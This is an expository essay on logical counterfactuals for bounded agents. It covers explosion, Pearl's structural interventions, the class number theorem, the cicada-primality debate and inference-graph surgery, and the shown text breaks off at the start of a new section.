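# Counterfactual reasoning about logical and mathematical facts in bounded agents

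## Why an agent would suppose that a mathematical fact is false

A logical counterfactual is a statement about what would follow if some truth of logic or mathematics were false, such as "If 91 were prime, it would have no divisor between 1 and 91." If a program in fact returns 1, then "If this program returned 0, its owner would get five dollars" is also a logical counterfactual. Philosophers have long argued about such statements as part of a wider class called counterpossibles, which are counterfactual conditionals whose "if" part could not have been true. Researchers who study machine decision-making became interested in them because a program that chooses between actions, and knows enough about itself, seems to need them.

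The central example in *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the difficulties facing an agent that is part of the world it reasons about, is a program that must take either a five or a ten-unit banknote and whose only goal is money. Suppose the program returns 1 to take the ten and 0 to take the five. Because it is deterministic, its instructions and input fix what it returns, so its output is a mathematical fact, like the remainder when 91 is divided by 8. The obvious way to choose is to work out what would follow from returning 0 and from returning 1, then return whichever does better. But the program will return only one of them, so one of the two calculations starts from a mathematical falsehood. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, ask which actions a procedure "could have taken" if it is going to select exactly one.

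Most software doesn't have this problem. A chess program treats its own move as a free input. It tries each legal move and scores the result, and nothing in its model of the game determines which move it will play. But if a program's model of the world includes its own code, its action is a fact about that world, which a good enough reasoner could work out in advance. Demski and Garrabrant describe the problem of logical counterfactuals as how to reason about taking action B when you can prove that you will take action A.

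### Proof, arithmetic and the limits of an agent

A statement here is a sentence of a formal language that is either true or false. A proof is a finite list of statements in which each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule, so a machine can check it. Peano arithmetic is the usual set of axioms for the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Under these axioms, every number has a successor, different numbers have different successors, and 0 is not the successor of any number. Addition and multiplication follow their step-by-step definitions. If a property holds for 0, and holds for n + 1 whenever it holds for n, then it holds for every number. Because numbers can encode the run of a program, Peano arithmetic can prove what any program that finishes returns, so it is a theorem that the banknote program returns the digit it does.

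An agent that knew every logical consequence of what it knows would have any theorem it could prove before it began to deliberate. This idealisation is called logical omniscience, and standard probability theory assumes it. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), a paper on assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved, illustrates this with a digit of π. Suppose the 87,653rd digit is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is a 7, because in classical logic a true statement is implied by every statement. By the laws of probability, a statement is never more probable than something it implies. So a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, even if it has computed nothing.

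Actual reasoners are bounded agents. They have limited time and memory, and they have not drawn every consequence of what they know. So until the banknote program has worked out its own digit, neither supposition contradicts anything it has derived. But a contradiction exists, and the program may find it with a little more computing.

### How one falsehood spreads

In classical logic, if a statement and its denial both hold, then every statement follows. This rule is known as explosion.

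1. P holds, and so does not-P.
2. Since P holds, "P or Q" holds.
3. Since "P or Q" holds and P does not, Q holds.

A similar argument works within arithmetic. Suppose that 2 + 2 = 5. Peano arithmetic proves that 2 + 2 = 4, so 4 = 5. Because different numbers have different successors, we can subtract 1 from both sides four times to get 0 = 1. Multiplying both sides by any number n gives 0 = n. Every number therefore equals 0, and every equation between whole numbers is true. These steps use only cancellation and multiplication, so a logician who rejected the three-line argument above would still have to deal with them.

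The banknote program leads to a contradiction sooner. It returns 1, so supposing that it returns 0 immediately gives 0 = 1. It then follows that the payoff for taking the five is five dollars, and also nothing, and also a million. Using probabilities does not solve the problem. The probability of an outcome given an action is the probability of both together divided by the probability of the action. Demski and Garrabrant point out that this is zero divided by zero for an agent that is certain it will not take the action.

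### Unsettled facts, known falsehoods and one's own output

There are three situations in which an agent might suppose that a mathematical fact is false, and a method that works in one may be useless in another.

Sometimes the agent does not yet know whether the statement is true. Someone who has never computed the 87,653rd digit of π can suppose that it is odd, then suppose that it is even. One of these is impossible, but both are consistent with everything the person has worked out so far. This resembles uncertainty about a coin that has landed out of sight, except that, as Garrabrant and colleagues stress, the person can work out the digit by thinking alone.

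Sometimes the agent knows that the supposition is false. Someone who knows that 7 × 13 = 91 can still wonder what would be different if 91 were prime. They already know that it isn't, so if the question has a sensible answer, they must set aside part of their knowledge to reach it, and something has to determine which part.

Sometimes the supposition concerns the output of the agent's own algorithm. That output is also unsettled when deliberation begins, but the agent cannot treat it like a digit of π, because the deliberation itself settles it. If the agent uses a conclusion about its output in calculating that output, the conclusion can help make itself true. The output may also matter in several places at once, when a copy of the program runs elsewhere or when somebody has predicted the choice. Such a prediction occurs in Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment that did much to motivate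 functional decision theory.

An account of logical counterfactuals for these situations has to prevent explosion. It should also respect locality, the requirement that changing one fact alters only what depends on it. If 91 were prime, for example, 2 + 2 would still be 4. And its verdicts should depend on what was supposed, so that supposing 91 is prime has different consequences from supposing 2 + 2 = 5. Vacuism, the view that every counterpossible is true simply because its "if" part is impossible, rejects this last requirement.

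A method could easily meet some of these demands by flipping the truth value of the one statement under discussion and changing nothing else. This would not make every statement derivable, and unrelated facts would stay the same. But the result would be useless to the banknote program, because the payoff would stay the same too. The method has to capture the payoff's dependence on the output.

Locality looks to me like the hardest of the three to pin down.

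If 91 is prime, then 7 × 13 is not 91. But 8 × 13 is 7 × 13 plus another 13, so it may no longer be 104. If it is not, 9 × 13 changes too, and so does most of the multiplication table. Classical implication cannot be used to decide where the changes stop, because any two theorems of Peano arithmetic are true and anything implies a truth, so they imply each other. Deciding this requires a finer notion of dependence.

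### Mathematicians already do this

Mathematical practice suggests that the demands are not confused and that sensible conclusions can follow from an impossibility. Proof by contradiction is the familiar example, but it is weak evidence because the contradiction is the goal, so explosion (the principle that a contradiction implies everything) does no harm. Better evidence comes from arguments in which mathematicians suppose something impossible and draw conclusions that stop well short of contradiction.

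Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of Fermat's last theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. If asked in 1993 what would follow if the theorem were false, a mathematician would have answered that non-modular elliptic curves exist. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions of a certain kind of cubic equation, and it is modular if it corresponds in a precise way to a highly symmetric function called a modular form. Kenneth Ribet had shown in the 1980s that a counterexample to Fermat's theorem would yield a non-modular curve. Andrew Wiles completed the proof of the theorem in 1994. Given that proof, the theorem's negation implies every statement by explosion, including that 1 equals 2 and that the square root of 2 is rational. The 1993 answer still seems more reasonable, and Wiles's proof did not change Ribet's argument.

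The theorem was still unsettled in 1993, so the example mainly shows that a bounded agent can give good answers before anyone has a proof. A stronger example comes from number theory, where mathematicians proved a theorem once by assuming a hypothesis and once by assuming its negation.

### The class number theorem

In some number systems, factorisation into primes is not unique. If √−5 is added to the whole numbers, for example, 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), and none of these factors can be broken down further. For the system built on √−d, where d has no repeated prime factor, the class number h(d) measures how far unique factorisation fails, and it equals 1 exactly when factorisation is unique. Carl Friedrich Gauss knew of nine values of d for which h(d) = 1, namely 1, 2, 3, 7, 11, 19, 43, 67 and 163. *An experimental AI-math challenge* (Tao, 2026) recounts that he believed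 the list was complete. Gauss also conjectured that h(d) grows without limit as d does, a statement known as the class number theorem.

The route to it runs through a formula. For d above 3 that leaves remainder 3 on division by 4 (for other large d only the constant changes),

h(d) = (√d / π) · L(1, χ).

Here L(s, χ) is a Dirichlet L-function, the sum of χ(n)/nˢ over all positive whole numbers n, and χ is a repeating pattern of 1s, −1s and 0s that d determines. Tao gives the case h(d) = 1, in which L(1, χ) = π/√d, or about 0.246 for d = 163. For the class number to stay small as d grows, L(1, χ) must become very small, which requires the L-function to have a zero very close to 1.

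Under the generalised Riemann hypothesis, no Dirichlet L-function has a zero with real part greater than 1/2. Erich Hecke's argument, which Edmund Landau published in 1918, assumes this hypothesis. If it holds, L(1, χ) is at least some constant divided by log d, so h(d) is at least a constant times √d / log d, which grows without limit.

In 1933 Max Deuring began from the other end. Suppose that the original Riemann hypothesis is false. That hypothesis concerns the zeta function ζ(s), the sum of 1/nˢ, so the supposition supplies a point ρ with real part greater than 1/2 at which ζ(ρ) = 0. Now take a large d with class number 1. Unique factorisation allows one to rewrite the product ζ(s)L(s, χ) as a sum over the values of a single expression, x² + xy + ((d + 1)/4)y². The terms with y = 0 add up to ζ(2s). Call the rest R:

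ζ(s) · L(s, χ) = ζ(2s) + R.

At any fixed s with real part above 1/2, other than s = 1, R shrinks towards zero as d grows. At s = ρ, the left side is zero because ζ(ρ) = 0. The right side approaches ζ(2ρ), which is not zero, because 2ρ has real part greater than 1 and the zeta function has no zeros there. So d cannot be too large, and only finitely many d have class number 1.

Louis Mordell showed in 1934 that the class number h(d) grows without limit if the Riemann hypothesis is false. In the same year, Hans Heilbronn showed that this also follows if any Dirichlet L-function has a zero that violates the generalised Riemann hypothesis. The class number was already known to grow without limit if the generalised hypothesis is true, so Heilbronn's result completed the proof.

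For the next 92 years nobody knew which half assumed something false. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, found with Anthropic's AI model Claude and written in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files passed a full machine check by the following day.

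Mathematicians use the name "generalised Riemann hypothesis" for claims of different breadth. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, specifies that it means Dirichlet L-functions only, which are all the class number theorem needs. The formal statement, which Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* prints in full, covers every Dirichlet character and excludes every zero with real part above 1/2. Heilbronn supposed this statement false. The release also proves the original hypothesis, which Deuring and Mordell had supposed false. Nine days later Axiom Math (2026), in *The Extended Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions of totally real fields*, extended the method to a wider family of functions. That family includes the product ζ(s)L(s, χ) in Deuring's argument, but the first proof already covered both factors.

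Deuring, Mordell and Heilbronn were therefore reasoning soundly from an impossibility, and their proofs remained correct after November 2026. But the principle of explosion now gives a very short proof that if the hypothesis fails, the class number never exceeds 10. Classical logic counts both this conditional and Heilbronn's as true.

A sceptic is right that Heilbronn's theorem needs no special theory, since it is an ordinary implication and ordinary logic certifies it. But ordinary logic does not distinguish this implication from the worthless one. The two differ in what their proofs draw on. Heilbronn's proof uses the misplaced zero and no fact that rules the zero out. Nobody had such a fact in 1934, so he could not have used one. Anyone who repeats the exercise today has to avoid such facts deliberately.

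Number theorists do follow such rules deliberately. In 1934 Heilbronn and Edward Linfoot showed that at most one d could join Gauss's nine. Their argument used a hypothetical tenth to exclude any others, so it put no upper bound on the tenth itself. Kurt Heegner proved in 1952 that there is no tenth, but work on bounding it continued. Tao credits Dorian Goldfeld with a 1976 argument that puts it below e⁷⁰⁰⁰, and Joseph Oesterlé with lowering that bound to e⁵⁵. In October 2026 Tao invited people to use AI tools to extract further bounds from new work on zeros of L-functions, on condition that they did not use Heegner's methods. Any bound holds if Heegner's theorem is allowed, because there is no tenth d, so Tao proposes to compare the strength of different arguments by the bounds they give without it.

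In the tenth-discriminant exercise, a person decides what to leave out and can do so by naming a theorem, but nobody tells the banknote program what to leave out. The program must set aside a fact that it may be able to derive from its own source code in a few steps, while keeping enough other facts to work out what each banknote is worth.

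## Causal counterfactuals and the attempt to extend them to mathematics

For ordinary events, causal modelling already provides a good method for deciding which facts to set aside and which to keep. The computer scientist Judea Pearl did much to shape this field. A causal model gives each variable its own equation. To suppose that a variable had a different value, we replace its equation with that value and solve the equations again.

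The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as its example. A slightly simplified version has four variables. The knob runs from 0 (off) to 3 (high). The igniter is 1 if somebody presses it and 0 otherwise. The flame also runs from 0 to 3, and the meat ends up anywhere from 0 (raw) to 3 (well done). There are two equations:

Flame = Knob × Igniter

Meat = Flame

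The knob and the igniter are exogenous, meaning their values come from outside the model, so they have no equations. The flame and the meat, which have equations, are endogenous. We can draw the model as a graph, with an arrow into each variable from every variable on the right-hand side of its equation. This graph is acyclic, meaning no path of arrows leads from a variable back to itself, so we can solve the equations in order, causes first.

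Suppose the knob is at 3 and somebody presses the igniter. The flame is then 3 × 1 = 3, and the meat is well done. How would the meat have turned out if the flame had been low?

1. Delete the equation Flame = Knob × Igniter.
2. Put Flame = 1 in its place.
3. Keep everything else, namely Knob = 3, Igniter = 1 and Meat = Flame.
4. Solve. The meat comes out at 1, which is rare.

This is an intervention, which Pearl writes as do(Flame = 1). The knob stays at 3. Someone who saw a low flame would guess that the knob was on low, but that inference from flame to knob relies on the equation that step 1 deleted.

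Deleting the equation also prevents explosion. If the old equation stayed in place, the flame would be 3 by calculation and 1 by supposition, so 3 would equal 1. Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, notes that Herbert Simon and Nicholas Rescher came close to the same definition in 1966. They could not remove this contradiction because they had no operation for deleting an equation.

The protection does not extend to suppositions that openly contradict themselves. If someone supposes that the flame was at both 1 and 2, no deletion removes the contradiction, and the usual rule counts every conditional with that supposition as trivially true. Causal modelling is therefore vacuist about such suppositions.

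### The full recipe

In the grill model we know everything. Usually some of the background is hidden, and we have to work it out from what happened before we change anything. Lecture slides from the University of Lübeck's *Counterfactuals* do this for a student called Joe. X is the encouragement he receives, H is his homework and Y is his exam score:

H = 0.5X + U₁

Y = 0.7X + 0.4H + U₂

U₁ and U₂ stand for everything else about Joe that affects his homework and his score. He had X = 0.5, H = 1 and Y = 1.5. What would he have scored if he had done twice as much homework?

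We first infer Joe's background values. The homework equation gives U₁ = 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and the score equation gives U₂ = 1.5 − 0.35 − 0.4 = 0.75. Next, we intervene by replacing the homework equation with H = 2. Finally, we recompute the score with Joe's value of U₂, which gives Y = 0.35 + 0.8 + 0.75 = 1.90. Pearl calls these steps abduction, action and prediction. Without abduction, we might have set U₂ to zero and predicted a score of 1.15, wrongly implying that extra homework would have lowered his score. When the evidence leaves several background values possible, abduction updates their probabilities instead.

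Pearl uses two sentences about the Kennedy assassination to distinguish counterfactual reasoning from ordinary inference. Most people accept "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" and reject "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have." For the first sentence, we keep the fact that Kennedy was killed and add Oswald's innocence as evidence. For the second, we change the model so that Oswald doesn't shoot, then recompute whether Kennedy dies. A person who hasn't worked out a digit of π can treat "it is odd" as possible evidence, as in the first sentence. Someone who knows that 91 is 7 × 13 and supposes it is prime needs something like the change to the model in the second.

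### Three properties of causal counterfactuals

Galles and Pearl (1998), in *An axiomatic characterization of causal counterfactuals*, identified three general properties of interventions. Y[x] denotes the value that Y takes when an intervention sets X to x. The example for reversibility comes from Halpern (2000), in *Axiomatizing Causal Reasoning*.

- Composition: if W[x] = w, then Y[x, w] = Y[x]. If turning the knob to 2 would produce a flame of 2, then turning the knob to 2 and also setting the flame to 2 by hand cooks the meat just the same.
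- Effectiveness: X[x] = x. If we set the flame to 1, it is at 1.
- Reversibility: if Y[x, w] = y and W[x, y] = w, then Y[x] = y. In the loop A = B, B = −A, with values −1, 0 and 1, setting A to 0 makes B 0, setting B to 0 makes A 0, and if we leave the loop alone both are 0.

In models without feedback, composition and effectiveness, along with some routine logical rules, are enough to derive everything that holds of interventions in general, including reversibility. Both properties also hold in the philosopher David Lewis's account, which evaluates a counterfactual at the possible worlds most similar to ours where its "if" part is true. Galles and Pearl concluded that, without feedback, the causal account adds no restrictions to Lewis's. Halpern qualified this in *From Causal Models To Counterfactual Structures* (2011), proving that the two accounts agree exactly if Lewis's structures are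 also free of feedback.

The properties are a useful test for any proposed logical counterfactual, and researchers have applied them to counterfactuals based on provability. They are harder to satisfy for a mathematical reasoner than for a grill. A reasoner who supposes that 2 × 6 = 13 but keeps the proof that it is 12 violates effectiveness in spirit, since it accepts the supposition only alongside its denial. Composition can fail because adding something that would have been true anyway can change the answer. If a bounded agent has time for a hundred steps of proof and we give it a lemma that it would have reached at step ninety, it saves ninety steps and may reach conclusions that it would otherwise have missed.

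Structural counterfactuals can also distinguish between logically equivalent suppositions, which looks odd for the grill but is encouraging for mathematics. "If the knob had been at 2, the meat would have been medium" is true. Suppose we add to the "if" part the tautology that the flame was either at 2 or not at 2. Under rules that the philosopher Rachael Briggs worked out, we must then also intervene on the flame and try every value, and the conditional comes out false. Given the axioms of arithmetic, all the statements that those axioms refute are equivalent, so a theory of logical counterfactuals has to distinguish between equivalent suppositions.

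### Does arithmetic have what the method needs?

We can intervene on the grill's flame because we can change how it is produced without changing how the rest of the grill works, for example by pouring in kerosene and lighting it with a match. This property is called modularity. *A Theory of Structural Determination* develops an account of causal structure in which every correct model is modular.

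Arithmetic has a structure similar to that of a causal model. The usual definition of multiplication consists of two equations, a × 0 = 0 and a × (b + 1) = a × b + a. So 2 × 6 is 2 × 5 plus 2, and 2 × 7 is 2 × 6 plus 2. We could treat each product as a variable that depends on the one before it. If we intervene to set 2 × 6 to 13, 2 × 7 becomes 15 and 2 × 8 becomes 17. But 3 × 6, which comes from 3 × 5, is still 18.

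An equally good definition of multiplication recurses on the first factor instead, with 0 × b = 0 and (a + 1) × b = a × b + b. Under this definition, 3 × 6 is computed as 2 × 6 plus 6, so the same intervention, setting 2 × 6 to 13, changes 3 × 6 to 19 and leaves 2 × 7 at 14.

| Product | Ordinary value | After setting 2 × 6 to 13, first definition | After setting 2 × 6 to 13, second definition |
|---|---|---|---|
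| 2 × 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 × 6 | 12 | 13 | 13 |
| 2 × 7 | 14 | 15 | 14 |
| 2 × 8 | 16 | 17 | 16 |
| 3 × 6 | 18 | 18 | 19 |
| 4 × 6 | 24 | 24 | 25 |

The two definitions provably give the same products, so they are interchangeable in ordinary mathematics, but the choice between them matters once we intervene. Modularity therefore has a counterpart in arithmetic, but it is a property of a particular way of computing products, not of the products themselves.

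Both definitions also give acyclic graphs, because each product depends only on earlier ones, but implications between theorems can form cycles. Given the other axioms of arithmetic, the principle of induction and the principle that every non-empty collection of numbers has a least member imply each other. Drawing an arrow for each implication gives a loop of the form A = B, B = A. Halpern uses this loop, with 0 and 1 as the possible values, to show that a system can have more than one solution, since both variables can be 0 or both can be 1. Reversibility then fails, because setting either variable to 1 makes the other 1, but without intervention both might be 0. Mathematicians can break such a loop by choosing one principle as an axiom, but another textbook may choose the other. Surgery on graphs of proofs, where the arrows follow the steps of an actual derivation, is an attempt to obtain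 an order without this arbitrary choice.

Experiments are harder to replace in mathematics. In a randomised trial, a coin flip decides who takes a drug, so the treatment does not depend on income, education or its other usual influences. Observational data can also help test a causal graph, because the graph predicts which variables should be statistically independent once we know the values of others. In arithmetic, nobody can set 2 × 6 to 13 and check whether 2 × 7 or 3 × 6 changes. There are also no correlations to study, because a quantity that never varies is statistically independent of everything.

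We could patch a computer's multiplication routine to return 13 for 2 × 6 and see what else changes. But the result would depend on which definition of multiplication the programmer had used, so it would be a fact about that program, and a different program for the same function might behave differently. This dependence may matter less to an agent reasoning about its own code, which is one reason some decision theorists draw graphs with a node for an algorithm.

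Experiments do not settle every causal counterfactual. Pearl gives the example of the fraction of patients who recovered with a treatment and would not have recovered without it. No trial can measure this directly, because nobody can both treat and not treat the same patient. We may still trust a causal model's answer if the model has done well on claims that experiments can check, but a graph of mathematical dependence has no such record.

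More general mathematics does not fill the gap. *Counterfactual spaces* (2026) defines counterfactuals on a product of spaces, one for each "world", and assumes very little about how the data arise. But its user must still specify the worlds, and the framework does not specify what a world with a different multiplication table would contain.

### The cicadas

The most developed attempt to apply these tools to arithmetic comes from the philosophy of explanation. On one popular view, part of what it means for C to explain E is that E would not have happened without C. Baron, Colyvan and Ripley (2017), in *How Mathematics Can Make a Difference*, extend this view to physical facts that have partly mathematical explanations. Alan Baker introduced their main example in 2005 as a case where mathematics seems indispensable to a scientific explanation.

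Some North American cicadas emerge every 13 years and others every 17. Ecological conditions restrict the cycle to between 12 and 18 years, and the cicadas do best if they rarely emerge together with predators that have cycles of their own. If a 14-year cicada meets a 2-year predator once, it will meet it at every emergence, while a 13-year cicada will meet it only at every second emergence, or once in 26 years. Since 13 is prime, no predator with a cycle of 2 to 12 years can be present at every emergence. So it seems that if 13 had not been prime, these cicadas would not have 13-year cycles.

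Baron and colleagues evaluate such a claim by choosing what to hold fixed, changing (or "twiddling") the fact in question, and following the effects through whatever they left free. They think that derivations like the one from 2 + 2 = 5 to 0 = 1 hold too much fixed. Suppose someone asks what would have happened if John had worn a blue jacket to a photo shoot instead of his green one. It would be silly to answer that his green jacket would have been blue, so green would be blue. We drop the fact that he wore the green jacket. They say we should likewise drop some of the arithmetic that conflicts with the supposition.

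Their rule for how much arithmetic to give up is to make the change and check for a contradiction. If they find one, they relax some of the arithmetic and check again, stopping at the largest body of arithmetic consistent with the change. If several are equally large, they choose between them according to the purpose of the question.

For the cicadas, Baron and colleagues suppose that 13 has the extra factors 2 and 6, so that 2 × 6 = 13. To accommodate this, they replace multiplication with multiplication* (written ×* here), which gives the same outputs except that 2 ×* 6 is 13. They call this a "surgical strike" on 13. Unlike both interventions in the table above, it leaves 2 ×* 7 at 14 and 3 ×* 6 at 18.

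To connect the altered arithmetic to the cicadas, they hold fixed the correspondence between numbers and lengths of time in years. Years must then follow the altered arithmetic, so 13 years divide into six 2-year periods or two 6-year periods. A 13-year cicada now meets predators with 2-year and 6-year cycles every time it emerges. The 13-year cycle is no longer advantageous, so the cicadas would not have evolved it.

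The method gives different answers for different impossibilities, as an account of logical counterfactuals should. Giving 17 the factors 2 and 6 would rule out 17-year cycles. Giving 12 the extra factors 5 and 7 would not affect the 13-year cicadas, because it only makes a 12-year cycle, which was already bad, worse. Giving 13 the factors 19 and 23 would not affect the 13-year cicadas either, because the ecological limits exclude predators with such long cycles.

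These verdicts depend a good deal on what people choose to hold fixed. Numbers represent many things besides years. If changing arithmetic also turned the inverse square law of gravity into an inverse cube law, galaxies would not form and there would be no cicadas. Baron and colleagues therefore hold fixed only the correspondence between numbers and cicada cycles, and allow numbers to stop corresponding to other things. They assume that the cicada counterfactual is true and ask what we would have to hold fixed to get that answer, but they don't claim to justify the choice.

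That is a reasonable way to study explanation, but an agent cannot use it to make a decision. The banknote program has to work out what it would receive if it returned 0, and the method would not help if the program needed that answer before it could choose what to hold fixed.

### Does the change stay local?

Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Counter Countermathematical Explanations*, argues that the surgical strike fails even in the example for which Baron and colleagues designed it. She starts from products that multiplication* is supposed to leave unchanged. Since 2 ×* 3 = 6 and 2 ×* 6 = 13, we get 2 ×* 2 ×* 3 = 13. But 2 ×* 2 = 4 and 3 ×* 4 = 12, so 2 ×* 2 ×* 3 = 12. The same product now has two values, which implies that 12 = 13.

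She considers several ways out, such as removing 12 from the numbers or giving up 2 × 2 = 4. She says each leads to an arithmetic so remote from ours that it is unclear why it should be relevant to explaining anything.

With the brackets put in, the two calculations look like this:

2 ×* (2 ×* 3) = 2 ×* 6 = 13

(2 ×* 2) ×* 3 = 4 ×* 3 = 12

These contradict each other only if multiplication* is associative, meaning that brackets make no difference. Multiplication* is not associative, but it is consistent as a list of inputs and outputs, with one output for each pair. So Kasirzadeh has shown that it breaks the associative law but has not derived a contradiction from it.

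Her wider complaint still holds after this correction. Baron and colleagues say that multiplication* preserves the theorems of ordinary multiplication, apart from whatever disruption comes with the new factors of 13. But changing a single entry in the multiplication table makes several of the most general theorems false, even though the other entries stay the same. The associative law fails. The distributive law fails too, because 2 ×* (5 + 1) is 13 while 2 ×* 5 + 2 ×* 1 is 12. So does unique factorisation, as Kasirzadeh points out, since 12 and 13 both break down into 2, 2 and 3.

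Choosing a different multiplication table would not avoid this. If 2 × 1 = 2 and the distributive law holds, then 2 × 6 is 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2, which is 12 by ordinary addition.

In *A Counterfactual Approach to Explanation in Mathematics*, Baron, Colyvan and Ripley (2020) extended their theory to explanations within mathematics. According to Kasirzadeh, they hold fixed the general principles "upstream" of a changed fact and let what lies "downstream" vary. She replies that this does not help with 13, because her calculation uses only the products of 2, 3 and 4, and these numbers come before 12 and 13 in any natural order. Her point about order seems right, and the two definitions of multiplication add to the difficulty, because 2 × 7 is downstream of 2 × 6 under one definition and 3 × 6 is under the other.

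Baron and colleagues gave a different kind of answer in the first paper, before Kasirzadeh wrote. They say we need to remove only the contradictions that bear on the question. When we suppose that Suzy did not throw a rock, we don't ask whether she still meant to throw it or whether her arm still moved. There may be inconsistencies in that part of the story, but we ignore them. They compare this to pushing a lump in a carpet away from the area we care about.

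This is a fair description of how people use counterfactuals, but the cicada verdict depends on the broken laws, so they are not harmless here. A 2-year predator that emerges in year 0 emerges again in years 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14. It can meet the cicadas in year 13 only if six consecutive 2-year cycles last 13 years. Under multiplication*, they do. But the total length of consecutive cycles is their sum, addition has not changed, and 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 is 12. The correspondence between numbers and years has to respect both addition and multiplication, so the conflict arises in the cicada case itself.

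One could also change addition so that 10 + 2 = 13, but 10 + 1 + 1 would still be 12, and two years would no longer be one year and then another. Alternatively, one could use the first definition of multiplication and let the predator's sixth cycle last three years, but that changes the predator's biology.

Another difficulty is deciding which change to make. The original claim was about what would happen if 13 were not prime, and 13 could fail to be prime in many ways. Kasirzadeh suggests a 13 whose only factor is 1. This is arguably a smaller change than giving 13 the factors 2 and 6, because it removes one factor instead of adding two. But a 13-year cycle would then be at least as good for the cicadas as before, so they would keep it.

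Causal modelling has the same problem with "or". In *Physical and Metaphysical Counterfactuals*, Pearl notes that the original structural account excluded suppositions such as "had X been x₁ or x₂". Briggs's rules allow them but require the conclusion to hold under every option. This makes "If 13 were not prime, these cicadas would not have 13-year cycles" false, because the conclusion fails if the factors of 13 are supposed to be 19 and 23. Baron and colleagues avoid the problem by specifying which factors 13 is supposed to have.

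*Counterfactual Scheming* (2020) proposes that a counterfactual is explanatory when it is an instance of a more general scheme. This might favour counterfactuals that give a cicada's life cycle extra factors matching a predator's cycle, since the same pattern covers both 13-year and 17-year cicadas. The proposal would help us choose which true counterfactuals to cite in an explanation, but we would still need to know which ones are true.

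The altered 13 may also no longer be 13. *Mathematical counterfactuals with number-theoretic antecedents and extra-mathematical explanation* argues that the change gives the numbers a different structure, so the counterfactual is no longer about the natural numbers. Baron and colleagues reply that a composite 17 would still lie between 16 and 18, and that we can simply stipulate which number we mean, as we do with Nixon when we imagine him losing an election. Stipulation may well settle which number we mean, but it does not establish the link between the altered number and actual years that the cicada verdict needs.

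### Mathematical facts as nodes in a graph

Baron and colleagues have a better answer to Kasirzadeh in the second half of their 2017 paper, where they draw a causal-style graph of the explanation without changing the multiplication table. Each node is a statement with the value 1 for true or 0 for false. Some statements are about insects, such as "There is a cicada predator with life cycle 2", and others are about numbers. A node with arrows into it takes the smallest of the incoming values, so it is true only if everything it depends on is true.

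One node represents the claim that 13 and 17 share no factor with 2 or 3. It depends on three others, which represent the claims that 13 is prime, that 17 is prime, and that a prime shares no factor with any other number. (The last should exclude multiples of the prime, since 13 and 26 share the factor 13.) Setting the first node to 0 removes its equation, and the change passes along the arrows to the final node, which represents the claim that cicadas evolve 13- and 17-year cycles, and sets it to 0 too. Removing the 2-year predator also sets the final node to 0, by the same kind of calculation.

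In the altered model, 13 is still prime and primes still share no factors with other numbers, yet 13 or 17 shares a factor with 2 or 3. This is a contradiction in ordinary logic, but it causes no problem in the model, for the same reason that a low flame with the knob on high caused none. A change to one node affects others only along the arrows, and the intervention has removed the arrows into the altered node. Kasirzadeh's calculation cannot begin because the model contains no products to combine.

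The change stays local because of how the graph was drawn, by people who already understood why cicadas have prime-numbered life cycles. They chose to place the primality of 13 upstream of the fact that 13 and 2 share no common factor. Someone who drew a finer graph, with a node for each product, would again face the problem of how changing one product affects the rest of the multiplication table.

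Metaphysicians use similar models for grounding, the relation between a fact and whatever it holds in virtue of. Jonathan Schaffer in 2016 and Alastair Wilson in 2018 both represented grounding with structural equations, treating it as a kind of causation or something close to it. In a stock example, Socrates and the set whose only member is Socrates could not exist without each other, but most philosophers think the set exists because Socrates does. The model has an arrow from Socrates to the set, so removing Socrates also removes the set, but removing the set leaves Socrates in place. Socrates existing without the set is impossible, but the model can still represent it. The same technique works when neither node could have been otherwise, as with the empty set and the set that contains only the empty set.

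*Mathematical Causation* goes further and argues that we should count mathematical constraints on the physical world as causal, because they share the structure of causal relationships and behave the same way under interventions. This similarity is weaker evidence than it sounds. Baron and colleagues observe that structural equations work in exactly the same way whether or not a node is mathematical. Any relation we write as an arrow will therefore behave like a causal one, even if we have drawn the arrow backwards.

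Philosophers broadly agree on the direction of the arrow between Socrates and his set, but they have no such agreement about 2 × 6 and 3 × 6, and no experiment could produce one. A bounded agent that wants to use this machinery on arithmetic, or on its own output, needs a way to determine the arrows before it knows the answer.

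## Editing a graph of inferences

Proofs are an obvious place to look for the arrows, since a proof shows which statements were derived from which. We could draw an inference graph, whose nodes are statements and whose edges are single steps of inference. We could then intervene on it as we did on the gas grill, by removing the edges that lead into a statement and marking that statement false.

This simple version fails. Let N be the statement that 91 is not prime. One proof of N uses two premises: 7 × 13 = 91, and no product of two smaller numbers is prime. If we draw an edge to N from each premise, the two edges mean that both premises are needed. But N also has a different proof, which doesn't use 7 or 13. Fermat's little theorem implies that if p is an odd prime, 2ᵖ⁻¹ leaves remainder 1 when divided by p. Since 2⁹⁰ leaves remainder 64 when divided by 91, N follows. The edges from this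 proof are an alternative to the first pair. A plain graph draws "both of these" and "either of these" in the same way, so we can't tell what should happen to N when one of its neighbours changes.

Another problem is that implications can form loops. Even N and not-not-N imply each other, so there is no first node from which to start recomputing.

Double negation also lets a proof bypass the cut. Suppose we cut every edge into N and mark N false. We can still derive not-not-N by both proofs, which contradicts the supposition, and anything that used to follow from N also follows from not-not-N. Bunthut (2020), a pseudonymous contributor to the AI Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, calls this problem "outthinking the counterfactual" in *Towards a Formalisation of Logical Counterfactuals*. Bunthut tries to solve it by cutting much more widely.

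### Proofs as walks

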